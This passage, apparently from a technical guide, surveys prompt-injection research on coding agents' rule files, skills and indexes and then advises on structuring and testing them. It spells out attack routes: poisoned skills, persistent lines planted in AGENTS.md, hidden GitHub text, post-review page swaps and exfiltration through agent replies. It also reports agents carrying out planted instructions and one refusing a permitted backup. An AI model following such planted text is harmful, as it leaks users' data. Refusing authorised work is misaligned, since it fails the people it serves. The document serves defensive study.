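| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | Off | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | On | 1 | 0.5% |

In the browser, the safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8 alone, so a developer who uses the model in a harness without them can't assume the 0.5% figure applies. The coding result is reassuring, but many coding agents also read web pages, and the restricted environment may not represent that work.

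The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. If the scenarios are a fair sample of what agents encounter, this result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario.

OpenAI has published less detail. According to VentureBeat, it reported only how well GPT-5.5 resisted known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the trade-press article *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the instruction is in material the model reads. About 2.9% of the indirect attacks therefore succeeded, but this rate can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 0.2% because nobody has run the two models on the same attacks.

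Outside tests are a useful check on developers' own tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether attackers can steal data or tamper with systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and claims that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for strong ones, but its results suggest that low attack success rates on one benchmark may not carry over to longer tasks.

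Other published rates for "prompt injection" measure something different. Cisco tested 15 models with adversarial prompts, and SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of the time in single exchanges and 24.7% in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 3.6% and 16.2% of the time, respectively. The prompts seem to have gone directly to the models, as if from a user. Such a test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it can recognise that a file or email has no authority.

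Even a good injection benchmark measures only $b$. An agent that ignored every found instruction would get a perfect score but couldn't do work that depends on following a README. To test whether an agent can tell which instructions have authority, researchers could put the same harmless instruction in the team's own rule file in some runs and in a file from a stranger's repository in others, then compare how often the agent complies.

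## Injected instructions in rule files, skills and indexes

Rule files, skills and indexes exist to instruct agents, so a planted instruction in one of them looks like the text around it. An agent has some reason to distrust an instruction on a web page, because it went there for information. In one set of tests from early 2026, researchers put plainly harmful instructions into skills. The most vulnerable agents carried out more than 60% of them, and the least vulnerable carried out fewer than 10%. Criminals have also used skills to steal passwords from real users.

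### Why these files suit an attacker

Many defences against injection look for instructions in text that should contain only data. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) point out that this can't work for a skill, because nearly every line of a skill is an instruction. Ranking sources by authority doesn't help much either. If a coding request gives authority to AGENTS.md, a harmful line in that file has the same authority as the useful ones.

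Instructions injected into rule files also persist across sessions. A hostile web page usually affects only the session in which the agent reads it, but the harness loads AGENTS.md again in each new session, so one injection gives the attacker many attempts. A poisoned line with a 5% chance of causing harm in each session would have about a 64% chance of causing harm at least once in 20 sessions if the sessions were independent, and a somewhat lower chance if they resemble each other.

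An index lists files by path and topic. A file can change while its entry stays the same, so someone who checks only the index would miss the change.

### From a contribution to an action

Suppose the project with migration 42 is open source and accepts changes from strangers. A contributor proposes a rule file that contains sensible advice on migrations and one harmful step, along with an index row that sends agents to the file for any work in `database/migrations`. A maintainer reads the row, skims the file and accepts both. Weeks later, a developer asks an agent to correct a column name. The agent finds the matching row and opens the file, which puts the harmful step in its context as part of the team's procedure. The step does harm only if the agent follows it and the harness allows the action.

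The developer never saw the contribution, and the maintainer who accepted it wasn't there when the agent ran. The index also helps the attacker, because a table of paths like Laravel's can lead an agent to a poisoned file just as well as to a good one.

An attacker may be able to plant a rule without a maintainer's involvement. Laravel's Boost gives the agent a tool for recording new rules, so an agent that mistook an instruction on a hostile web page for a team convention could write it into the rules folder, where later agents would find it among the team's own files.

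Some projects already keep instructions for agents in places where strangers can write. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but passes on to agents. They confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text meant for agents. In 1,519 of these, a project was coordinating its own agents, for example by marking a task as taken. Anyone who can comment can imitate such markers, 47 of which, in ten projects, recorded an approval or a skipped check.

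### One author for the description and the instructions

In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues observe that the person who writes a skill's instructions also writes the description used to select it. The skill format includes no check that the two agree. A skill can be described as an image converter but contain instructions to do something else, and a user who reads only the description before installing it won't notice.

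The user usually writes the request, so Li and colleagues go too far when they add that a skill's author controls both inputs to the agent's decision. But *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) studies an attacker who publishes both a skill and a reusable prompt for other people to copy. If a user installs the skill and pastes in the prompt, the attacker has shaped both inputs. Neither text explicitly orders the agent to select the skill, so a filter that looks for such orders would find nothing. The study covers only the choice of skill and doesn't measure any harm afterwards.

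*MetaCascade* (2026) studies attacks on skill descriptions when a retriever shortlists skills for an agent to choose from. It counts an attack as successful only if the retriever shortlists the malicious skill and the agent then selects it. This is a stricter standard than in work that tests the two steps separately.

A skill's description can also do damage without the agent opening the skill, because it is in the context from the start of every session. A reviewer who studies the instructions but skims the header containing the description can therefore miss an injection that every session loads.

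### How often agents follow a poisoned skill

For a demonstration in their 2025 paper, Schmotz's group took a skill that Anthropic publishes for editing presentations and added an instruction to run a supposed backup. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it also uploaded the presentation to an outside server and described the upload as a backup in its closing summary. The paper reports no success rates.

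Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, measured them. They planted instructions in 23 skills and combined these with ordinary tasks to make 202 pairs. Some of the instructions, such as deleting the user's files, are harmful in any setting. Others, such as copying files to a server, may be fine if the organisation allows them. The researchers tested this second kind with no policy, with a policy among the agent's standing instructions that permitted the action, and with one that prohibited it. Each model ran in its maker's own harness, and a language model judged from the command history and the files whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction. These are the shares that agents carried out:

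| Model | Always harmful | No policy | Policy permits | Policy prohibits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
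| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |

The last two columns show how well an agent can tell when an instruction has authority, because the instruction stays the same and only the policy changes. An ideal agent would carry out 100% of the permitted actions and 0% of the prohibited ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the widest gap, at 29.5 points, but still carried out 45% of the prohibited actions. Opus 4.5 carried out permitted actions less often than prohibited ones. In one transcript, it treated the permission as part of the attack. That suspicion was reasonable, since the permission and the planted instruction named the same unfamiliar server, but it would also stop a company from authorising a real backup. Haiku 4.5 looks safest, but with no policy it completed only 65% of the users' tasks, compared with 78% to 96% for the other models in the table.

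The paper gives two different rates for Haiku 4.5 with no policy, 41% in its discussion and 8.6% in its full results. The table above uses the full results. Schmotz and colleagues ran their tests before the release of Opus 5 and the other models that did best on general injection benchmarks, so today's rates may be lower.

Adding a sentence to the description also raised the average attack success rate across three models from 38.7% to 52.8%. When a policy prohibited the action, the added sentence raised the rate from 26.1% to 43.7%, undoing much of the policy's effect. Putting the harmful step in a bundled script raised the success rate for policy-dependent instructions from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

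Other studies poisoned files in the project rather than skills. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) attacked the AI code editor Cursor, through poisoned rule files according to Nakibly and Babo, and succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of attempts, depending on the kind of project. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) used newer models and put the attack in a configuration file or a test file, which the agent would meet when preparing the project or running its tests. These are the success rates with the standard wording of the request:

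| Harness and model | Configuration file | Test file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

The percentages suggest that each rate comes from roughly 40 runs, so small differences could be due to chance. But the gap between 51.3% and 11.8% for the same model in two harnesses is too large for chance to explain.

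### Instructions that stay after the attack

A skill that can write files can also add a line to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. That line then guides the agent even in sessions where the agent never opens the skill, and the line stays in the file after the user deletes the skill. Li and colleagues conclude that removing a malicious skill isn't enough to repair the damage.

This kind of attack has two stages. The agent must let outside text into a lasting file, then act on that text in a later session. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, tested the stages separately. Their benchmark has 150 cases for each stage, covering AGENTS.md, skills and three other files in which personal assistants such as OpenClaw keep their memory and character. In the first-stage cases, the harmful text was on a web page or in a document that the agent read for its task. In the second-stage cases, it was already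 in the file.

| Harness and model | Planting succeeded | Later harm | User's task done (planting cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 44.7% | 76.0% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| SeClaw, GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 39.3% |
| SeClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

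These rates cover only cases in which the attack had already worked on a trial agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw, so they don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. Of 1,500 generated cases, only 20.1% of the planting kind and 46.1% of the later-harm kind passed this test. The trial agent's own rates in the final benchmark were 81.3% and 90.7%, so even it didn't fall for every case again.

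Comparisons between harnesses are more informative. SeClaw, a harness built for security, cut Sonnet 4.5's planting rate from 62% to 6%, but the agent also finished fewer tasks. The two coding agents are harder to compare with the rest because they apparently ran only part of the benchmark. All their figures are possible with 60 cases, but a rate of 65.0% is impossible with 150.

Among the lasting files, AGENTS.md was the most dangerous once poisoned. Instructions planted in it led to harm in 50.9% of cases on average across five harnesses and three models, and in 77.8% of cases in OpenClaw. Skills were the hardest to plant in almost every harness, because the agent had to fetch and install a whole package instead of adding a line to a text file.

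### Attacks on real users and products

The best-confirmed cases are two flaws in Claude Code that the security company Check Point disclosed in February 2026. According to Li and colleagues, one flaw let a malicious repository's settings run commands on the developer's computer as soon as Claude Code started, before it asked whether to trust the folder. The other let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's traffic, including its access token, to an attacker. Both flaws are listed in the public register of vulnerabilities and have been fixed, in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

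Criminals have made more use of skill marketplaces. In the ClawHavoc campaign, disclosed on February 1, 2026, attackers used ClawHub, the main source of skills for OpenClaw, to distribute packages that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company Antiy traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Publishing a skill required only a skill file and an account more than a week old.

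In July 2026, a malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, recorded more than 1.7 million installations before the platforms removed it. Attackers in these campaigns inflate download counts to look trustworthy, so the number of people harmed could be far smaller. The platforms acted within twelve hours of the warning, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines because a skill is a folder of files, with no mechanism for recalling copies. Li and colleagues rely on security companies for their accounts of both campaigns. These companies know the field well but also sell protection against such attacks.

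Attacks in ordinary project text seem to be much rarer. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in issues, pull requests and comments, about one in 3.3 million items. They also found attacks in the README files of 4 of the 2 million most popular repositories. They counted only hidden text and did not examine rule files. Many of the 43 attacks were targeted, with 24 addressing a particular agent that the project used and 19 appearing in repositories of large technology companies.

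### Defences and where they fail

A team can review changes to rule files as strictly as changes to code. That would probably catch a crude version of the migration attack, but reviewers can only judge the text they can see. According to Li and colleagues, Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in rule files, and the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor then produced insecure code without mentioning it. Software can strip hidden text before an agent reads it. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. But stripping hidden text doesn't remove harmful rules written in visible text. Those are harder to notice in a long file, and one of the skills in *Skill-Inject* has 253,000 characters.

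Some harnesses ask the developer to trust a folder before they load its settings. The developer usually has to trust or reject the whole folder, often without having read it, and in the Claude Code flaw the commands ran before the developer was asked. Approval of a skill is similarly weak because it applies to the skill's identity, not its content, so a later version keeps the approval the user gave an earlier one.

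Scanning for suspicious text can catch most poisoned skills, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on. Schmotz and colleagues asked models whether they would recommend each skill. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and 4.4% of the poisoned ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 35.3% of the poisoned ones. If 100 skills in a collection of 10,000 were malicious, Opus 4.5 would flag about 96 of them along with 287 harmless ones, so about three in four warnings would be wrong. False alarms were more common in Nakibly and Babo's study of attacks on GitHub. Manual review confirmed 32 of the 1,019 items that their classifier labelled as attacks, and found 11 more attacks among items with a milder label.

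Scanners also miss malicious content in material they don't read. *SkillScreen* (2026) examines a skill's written instructions and leaves harm that exists only in bundled code to other tools. *MalSkillBench* (2026) lists the description, the instructions and scripts as the three places where malicious content can sit. The content may also be outside the skill. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a harmless skill that sent agents to a documentation page the researchers controlled. They changed the page after the skill had passed review and reported reaching more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had cleared the skill.

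Pinning a skill to a fixed version stops its author from changing it after approval, but it couldn't have stopped that attack because the skill's own files never changed. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills refer to outside sources of instructions that someone else could alter. Scripts that download other software have the same weakness unless they also pin the versions they download. If the pinned version of a skill was already malicious, pinning keeps it in place.

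Limits on tools and network access work even when the agent has been fooled. Harnesses differ widely in the limits they set. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex combines rules for commands, a model that reviews requests for approval and a sandbox enforced by the operating system, while the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent limits only cost and the number of steps. In the 2025 demonstration, the web version of Claude blocked the upload because it allowed network traffic only for installing packages, but the researchers then found a way to leak data through the agent's reply to the user. A skill's own list of permitted tools is a weak limit because Claude Code applies it but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. Making AGENTS.md and the settings read-only while the agent works, as Li and colleagues suggest, would also help, although an agent with a tool for recording rules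 would then need the user's approval each time it recorded one.

Users tire of confirming each risky action, which makes confirmation a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the 2025 demonstration, Claude Code requested permission to run Python, and the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. They had approved ordinary editing, but their approval also covered the upload. Users can't rely on the agent to warn them either. In *Beyond the Payload*, agents alerted the user in 20% to 39% of runs when the attack was in a configuration file, but in only 3% to 10% when it was in a test file.

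### What selective loading does to the risk

An agent that loads files only when it needs them reads less untrusted text in each task. Suppose one file in a collection is poisoned. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent opens it, and $f$ the chance that the agent acts on it once it is in the context. If the harness preloads everything, the risk in one task is $f$. If the agent chooses what to open, the risk is

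$$R = q f,$$

as long as the description does no harm by itself. With $f = 0.3$, an agent that opens the file in one task out of twenty runs a risk of 1.5% instead of 30%.

But the attacker writes the description and can try to raise $q$. If a broad or flattering description gets the file opened in 80% of tasks, the risk is 24%, only a fifth lower than with preloading. In the experiments on large skill collections, agents seldom opened skills they didn't need, but those skills weren't written to attract them. Preloading removes the agent's choice of whether to open the file, so the attacker can't influence it, but it also gives the poisoned text a chance to act in every task, including unrelated ones.

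*Skill-Inject* and *AutoRedClaw* don't show which effect is larger, because neither compares the same poisoned collection with and without preloading. The formula also leaves out rules that protect the user. Suppose the team's rule against sending database contents outside the company is in `security.md`, which agents open only for security work. An agent correcting a column name would open the poisoned migration file but not `security.md`, so it would have the harmful step in its context without the rule that prohibits it.

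## How to write instructions that agents load selectively

Suppose the project with migration 42 has grown, and `.ai/rules` now holds 40 files of 500 tokens each. If the harness loads them all, every task starts with 20,000 tokens of rules. If it loads only an index with 25 tokens per entry, a task starts with 1,000 tokens, and opening two files brings the total to 2,000.

Opening files takes extra calls, which reduces the saving. Suppose the context already holds 30,000 tokens, cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and the agent opens the two files in separate calls. Rereading the context in those two calls costs the same as 6,000 uncached tokens. Loading all 40 files would add 18,000 tokens of new text, so the index is cheaper even in a short session. But an agent can't follow a rule in a file it hasn't opened, so the team has to decide which rules it can accept an agent missing.

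### Two ways to lose a rule

For an agent to apply a rule, the rule has to enter its context and the agent has to obey it:

$$P(\text{applied}) = P(\text{opened}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{opened}).$$

If the harness loads the rule itself, $P(\text{opened})$ is 1. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Where the migration rule is | Opened | Obeyed once opened | Applied |
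|---|---|---|---|
| In one of 40 preloaded files | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| In a file listed in the index | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| In one line of AGENTS.md, with the other rules indexed | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 0.80 is based on the assumption that an agent obeys each rule a little less reliably when it has many others to follow. Eliav found such a decline in short essays, but nobody has measured it for a project's rule files. With these numbers, the index beats preloading everything only if the agent opens the right file more than 0.80/0.90 = 89% of the time. In Han and colleagues' tests, some models opened skills more often than that and others far less often, so whether the index helps or hurts could depend on the model.

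A rule's importance can justify preloading it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of the team's next 1,000 tasks involve correcting an old migration, and that an agent that hasn't read the rule still adds a new migration half the time out of habit. The agent makes 8 bad edits if the rule is in an indexed file and 5 if it is in AGENTS.md.

At $5 per million input tokens and 30 calls per task, preventing those three edits costs about 39 cents over the 1,000 tasks with a 20-token line, or $9.75 with a 500-token file. Either is worth paying if each bad edit takes up half a day of an engineer's time. If the rule were about the order of import statements, three slips might take up one minute of a reviewer's time, and preloading the whole file would be a waste.

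In general, let $m$ be the number of tasks the rule applies to, $o$ the chance that the agent opens it, $b$ the chance that it does the right thing with the rule in context, and $h$ the chance that it does so without the rule. If $L$ is the loss from one violation and $C$ the cost of carrying the rule through every task, preloading pays when

$$m\,(1-o)(b-h)\,L > C.$$

This inequality applies to each rule separately. Tokens are so cheap that many of the 40 files might satisfy it, and preloading them all would bring back the 20,000 tokens. If extra rules also lower $b$ for the others, each addition causes a loss that $C$ doesn't include. A team should therefore preload the few rules with the largest expected loss and leave the rest in the index.

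### Sorting the 40 files

The two factors suggest an order in which to sort the rules:

1. Delete any rule that the agent would follow anyway. When $h$ is close to $b$, the text gains nothing. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, suggests asking whether knowing an instruction would change what the agent does.
2. If even one violation is unacceptable, enforce the rule with a permission, a test or a hook. No wording raises $b$ to 1.
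3. Put rules that apply to every task in the always-loaded file, along with the few that pass the inequality by a wide margin.
4. Attach rules about one part of the code to its paths, through the harness if it can match paths and otherwise through the index.
5. List rules about a concept, such as money, under the words a developer would use in a request, and repeat those words in the file so that a text search finds it.
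6. Turn long procedures into skills, whose descriptions say when to use them.

A rule can belong in several places. The append-only rule needs enforcement, a line in AGENTS.md and a file with the details. For enforcement, a permission that blocks edits to the whole migrations folder would be too blunt, because it would also block new migrations. A hook can check whether the file already exists on the main branch. Unless the hook covers shell commands too, though, an agent could change the file with one. The team can close this gap by running a check before merging:

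```
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=MDR origin/main...HEAD -- \
  'database/migrations/*' 'plugins/*/migrations/*'
```

The check lists every migration that the branch has modified, deleted or renamed, and fails if the list isn't empty. The error message can include "add a new migration instead", which puts the rule in the agent's context when the agent needs it. The team also needs a way to approve exceptions, such as edits to a migration that has never run anywhere.

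Suppose the team deletes 2 of the 40 files, moves 3 into AGENTS.md, ties 24 to paths, lists 7 by concept and turns 4 into skills. AGENTS.md now holds 1,500 tokens of rules and 31 index entries (775 tokens), and the four skill descriptions take about 100. If the agent opens two files, a task uses 3,375 tokens. That is more than the 2,000 for a pure index but about a sixth of the original 20,000, and the agent no longer has to find the rules that apply everywhere.

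### The index and one rule file

Here is a shortened AGENTS.md for this project, with 7 of the 31 entries:

```markdown
# AGENTS.md

- Never edit, rename or delete a migration that is on `main`. Add a new one.
- Run `make check` before you finish. Leave the full test suite to CI.
- Ask the user before you send project data to an outside service.

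## Rules for particular work

Check both tables before you plan, and again once you know which files
you will change. Read every file that matches.

| If you will change | Read |
|---|---|
| `database/migrations/**`, `plugins/*/migrations/**` | `.ai/rules/database.md` |
| `app/Jobs/**` | `.ai/rules/jobs.md` |
| `resources/views/**` | `.ai/rules/views.md` |
| `tests/**` | `.ai/rules/testing.md` |

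| If the task involves | Read |
|---|---|
| prices, refunds, tax, currency, rounding | `.ai/rules/money.md` |
| customer names, emails, addresses, exports, logs | `.ai/rules/personal-data.md` |
| dates, deadlines, schedules, time zones | `.ai/rules/time.md` |

If nothing matches, search `.ai/rules` for the main nouns in the task.
```

The tables are in AGENTS.md, so the agent sees them without opening another file. The instruction to check them twice is for requests like "fix the misspelt customer field", where the agent learns only later that it has to change a migration. The entry for migrations covers both folders that contain them. The rule about outside services is in the always-loaded part because an agent working on a migration would have no reason to open a file about security.

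The file `.ai/rules/database.md` could look like this:

```markdown
---
paths:
  - "database/migrations/**"
  - "plugins/*/migrations/**"
---
# Migrations: changing tables, columns and schema

Do not edit, rename or delete a migration that is on `main`.
Databases that have run it will not run it again.

To correct an old migration, run `make migration` and put the change in the new file. You may edit a migration that exists only on your branch.

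Before you finish, run `make migrate-copy`. It applies the new migration
to a copy of the staging database and must exit without errors.

Goal, not yet true everywhere: every migration has a `down` step that
undoes it. Numbers 1 to 29 have none. Leave those alone, and write a
`down` step for each new migration.
```

The agent can check each of these instructions. A similar rule that Kearns gives as an example, "Do not modify an existing applied migration", is harder to check, because an agent can easily tell whether a script is on `main` but often can't tell which databases have applied it. The file also gives the reason for the rule, which may help the agent with cases that the rule doesn't mention. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the directives for agents gave no reason.

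Kearns recommends the same precision for commands. "Run the tests" leaves the agent to work out which tests to run and from where. Even an experienced Go programmer could use the wrong command to build Kubo. The project's AGENTS.md tells agents to use `make build` instead of `go build`, because the Makefile adds settings that the program needs.

There is little evidence that precise files help. The Agentic AI Foundation, which published the guide, compared five runs with a short AGENTS.md and five without. On the harder task, the agent lost time finding its way around the repository or ran an unrequested production build in two of the runs without the file and in none of the runs with it. If the file had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur 44% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

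### What four harnesses do with these files

The team still has to check how its harness loads each file. These are the main routes in the documentation for Claude Code (October 2026), Cursor (August), Codex (June) and GitHub Copilot:

| | Always loaded | Loaded for matching files | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md; rules without `paths` | Rules with `paths`; context files in subfolders | Under 200 lines per CLAUDE.md |
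| Codex | AGENTS.md files from the project root to the starting folder | None | 32 KiB for all of them, by default |
| Cursor | AGENTS.md; rules with `alwaysApply: true` | Rules with `globs`; AGENTS.md in subfolders | Under 500 lines per rule |
| GitHub Copilot | `copilot-instructions.md` | `.instructions.md` files with `applyTo` | Two pages |

Claude Code has changed since the experiments described earlier. According to Anthropic, it can now read AGENTS.md directly, but by default only if the working folder and the folders above it contain no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. Adding a private CLAUDE.local.md therefore stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md, unless the developer changes a setting. Path-scoped rules now also load when the agent prints a single matching file with a shell command such as `cat`, so the agent is less likely to bypass them by accident.

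Harnesses differ in how they handle a rule file with no path pattern. Claude Code loads it at the start of every session. Copilot's code review ignores it, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025). According to Cursor's *Rules*, Cursor loads a rule with neither a pattern nor a description only when a developer names it in the chat. One example on that page is a set of migration rules with neither, so an agent editing a migration wouldn't receive them unless someone mentioned them.

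Small errors in the files can change how they load, often without any warning. If Claude Code can't parse a rule's header, it loads the rule as if it had no `paths`, so a typo can make a selective rule always load. Cursor ignores files in its rules folder that end in `.md` instead of `.mdc`. According to GitHub, Copilot in editors doesn't read AGENTS.md files outside the workspace's top folder by default, so a rule that works in a subfolder with Cursor may not load in Copilot.

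For the 40-file project, the team could place links to its 24 path-based rules in `.claude/rules`, and Claude Code would load them without the agent consulting the index. The team shouldn't link the seven concept rules, because they have no paths and would load every time. Codex has no path-scoped rules, so its agent has to use the index. The team couldn't load all 40 files into Codex with the default settings, because at about four characters per token they come to some 80,000 characters, more than twice the limit.

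Path-scoped rules can also drop out of a long session. When Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but a path-scoped rule returns only when the agent next works with a matching file. This is another reason to keep the most important line in the always-loaded file.

Advice on length varies. The figure for Copilot comes from a prompt that GitHub suggests for having an agent write the file. The prompt also bans task-specific instructions. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions*, one project's own policy, limits AGENTS.md to 200 lines and each guide it links to 300. When a file gets too long, contributors must split or prune it and are not allowed to compress the prose.

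None of these sources reports an experiment that supports its limit. Anthropic warns that agents follow instructions less reliably when files are longer, but McMillan found no such effect when testing a single rule. The number of rules and how hard they are to follow probably matter more than the line count, so a team gains little by shortening sentences while keeping every rule.

### Keeping the index and the rules up to date

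The team shouldn't maintain the index by hand. As in Laravel's Boost, a script can build it from the headers of the rule files. People will also edit rule files directly, so the script should run on every proposed change and reject it in three cases:

1. A rule file has neither a path pattern nor a list of search terms, so the script can't write an entry for it.
2. A path pattern matches no file in the project.
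3. The index in the repository differs from the one the script generates.

The second check catches rules that stop loading after someone moves a folder. To measure how often context files contain wrong paths, Ghimire and Damian compared 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,602 context files with the code. Their program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were examples or placeholders. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of all the mentions were real errors. Slightly more than half of these paths had been wrong from the start, and the others became wrong when someone removed or moved the file.

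Teams usually correct an outdated path immediately or leave it uncorrected. Of the mentions that became outdated, 61% had been removed or corrected by the end of the study, most of them in the same commit that moved the code. The other 39% were still there, a median of 59 days after the path disappeared. A check for outdated paths should therefore run while the person moving the code is still working on it. The check can often suggest the correction too, since 27 of the 76 wrong paths in the sample had a file of the same name elsewhere in the project.

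Rules need a different check, because most of the broken ones never held. Ghimire and Damian found 33 import rules that were broken from the start and only 4 that held at first and broke later. For 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. Monitoring for new violations would miss most of these violations, so the team should test each rule against the existing code when adding it.

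Many of these rules seem to describe the code a team wants. One project told agents not to import MUI, an interface library it was removing, while its code still had 132 such imports. By the end of the study, 74 were left, so the rule was accurate as a goal. Ghimire and Damian advise developers to mark such rules as goals, list the current exceptions and say which way the code is moving. The last paragraph of `database.md` does this for the `down` step. If a linter (a program that checks code against fixed rules) can enforce the rule, the team can give it a list of the old violations so it rejects only new ones.

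Programs can't check every rule. Ghimire and Damian could turn only about half of the sentences stating an import rule into checks, and imports are among the easier things to test. They studied open-source projects. They followed each context file for a median of 67 days, so more rules may go out of date over a longer period.

For rules that a program can't check, the header can name an owner and the date of the last review. Claude Code ignores these fields and removes the header before passing the rule to the model, so they use no tokens. The reviewer should also look for injected instructions and delete rules that no longer change what agents do.

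A model can help with the review. In Claude Code, the command `/doctor prompt-audit` looks for contradictions, instructions written for older models and references to missing files, and proposes edits for the developer to accept. Anthropic gives no figures on how many problems the command finds or how many of its warnings are wrong.

### Testing the arrangement

A team can replace the invented probabilities with its own measurements. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of the evidence on testing and running such agents, Jarmak (2026) finds that an improvement in one part of a system often fails to reach the final result. The team should therefore record five results separately:

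| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Opening | Share of runs in which the text of a needed rule entered the context, from the record of tool calls and loaded files |
| Compliance | Share of runs with the rule in context in which the agent obeyed it, according to a program that examines the changes |
| Needless opening | Share of runs in which the agent opened a rule file that didn't apply |
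| Task success | Share of runs that pass tests the agent can't edit |
| Cost | Total price of all model calls, including cached text, and working time |

Claude Code's `InstructionsLoaded` hook logs which instruction files the harness loads, when and why. Developers still need the record of tool calls to see which files the agent opened itself. Codex has an optional log of the AGENTS.md files it loaded. Asking an agent to list its instructions is a quick check for loading errors, but it shouldn't count as a measurement, because the question directs the agent's attention to those instructions.

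Success should also be checked independently of the agent. In one set of runs Jarmak reports, a model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. For migrations, the tests should include a database on which migration 42 has already run, because a bad edit would go unnoticed on an empty one.

The plan itself could have six steps:

1. Write ten tasks that each need one of the rules and ten that resemble them but need none. Include indirect requests, such as the one about the misspelt customer field.
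2. Set up four versions of the project: no rules, all 40 files preloaded, the index alone, and the index with the most important rules in AGENTS.md.
3. Fix the model, the harness and their settings, and record the version numbers.
4. Run every task ten times in each version, in random order, starting each run from a fresh copy of the project.
5. Calculate the five results for each task, then compare the versions task by task, so that a difference in difficulty between tasks doesn't look like an effect of the rules.
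6. Keep failed and timed-out runs in the totals.

The version without rules measures $h$, the share of correct behaviour that comes from habit. The preloaded version shows how well the agent obeys rules when it has all of them, and the index version gives the opening rate $o$. Compliance in the index version covers only runs where the agent opened the file, which may be those where the need for the rule was most obvious. The team should therefore also compare how often agents acted correctly across all runs of each version.

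This plan takes 800 runs, or about $800 at a dollar each, but each version has only 100 runs in which a rule applies. If the true opening rates for two versions were 85% and 95%, the experiment would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference, and a lower chance if repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. A team with less money could test two versions and stop each run at the agent's first edit. This would show whether the agent opened the rule in time, but not whether it followed the rule.

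If agents rarely open `database.md`, the team should reword its index entry, have the harness load the file by path, or move the rule into AGENTS.md. If agents open the file and still edit old migrations, the team should clarify the rule or enforce it. If they often open it when they don't need it, the index entry is probably too broad. If they open it, follow the rule, and then fail the task, the rule itself may be wrong, in which case a better index would lead agents to apply it in more tasks.
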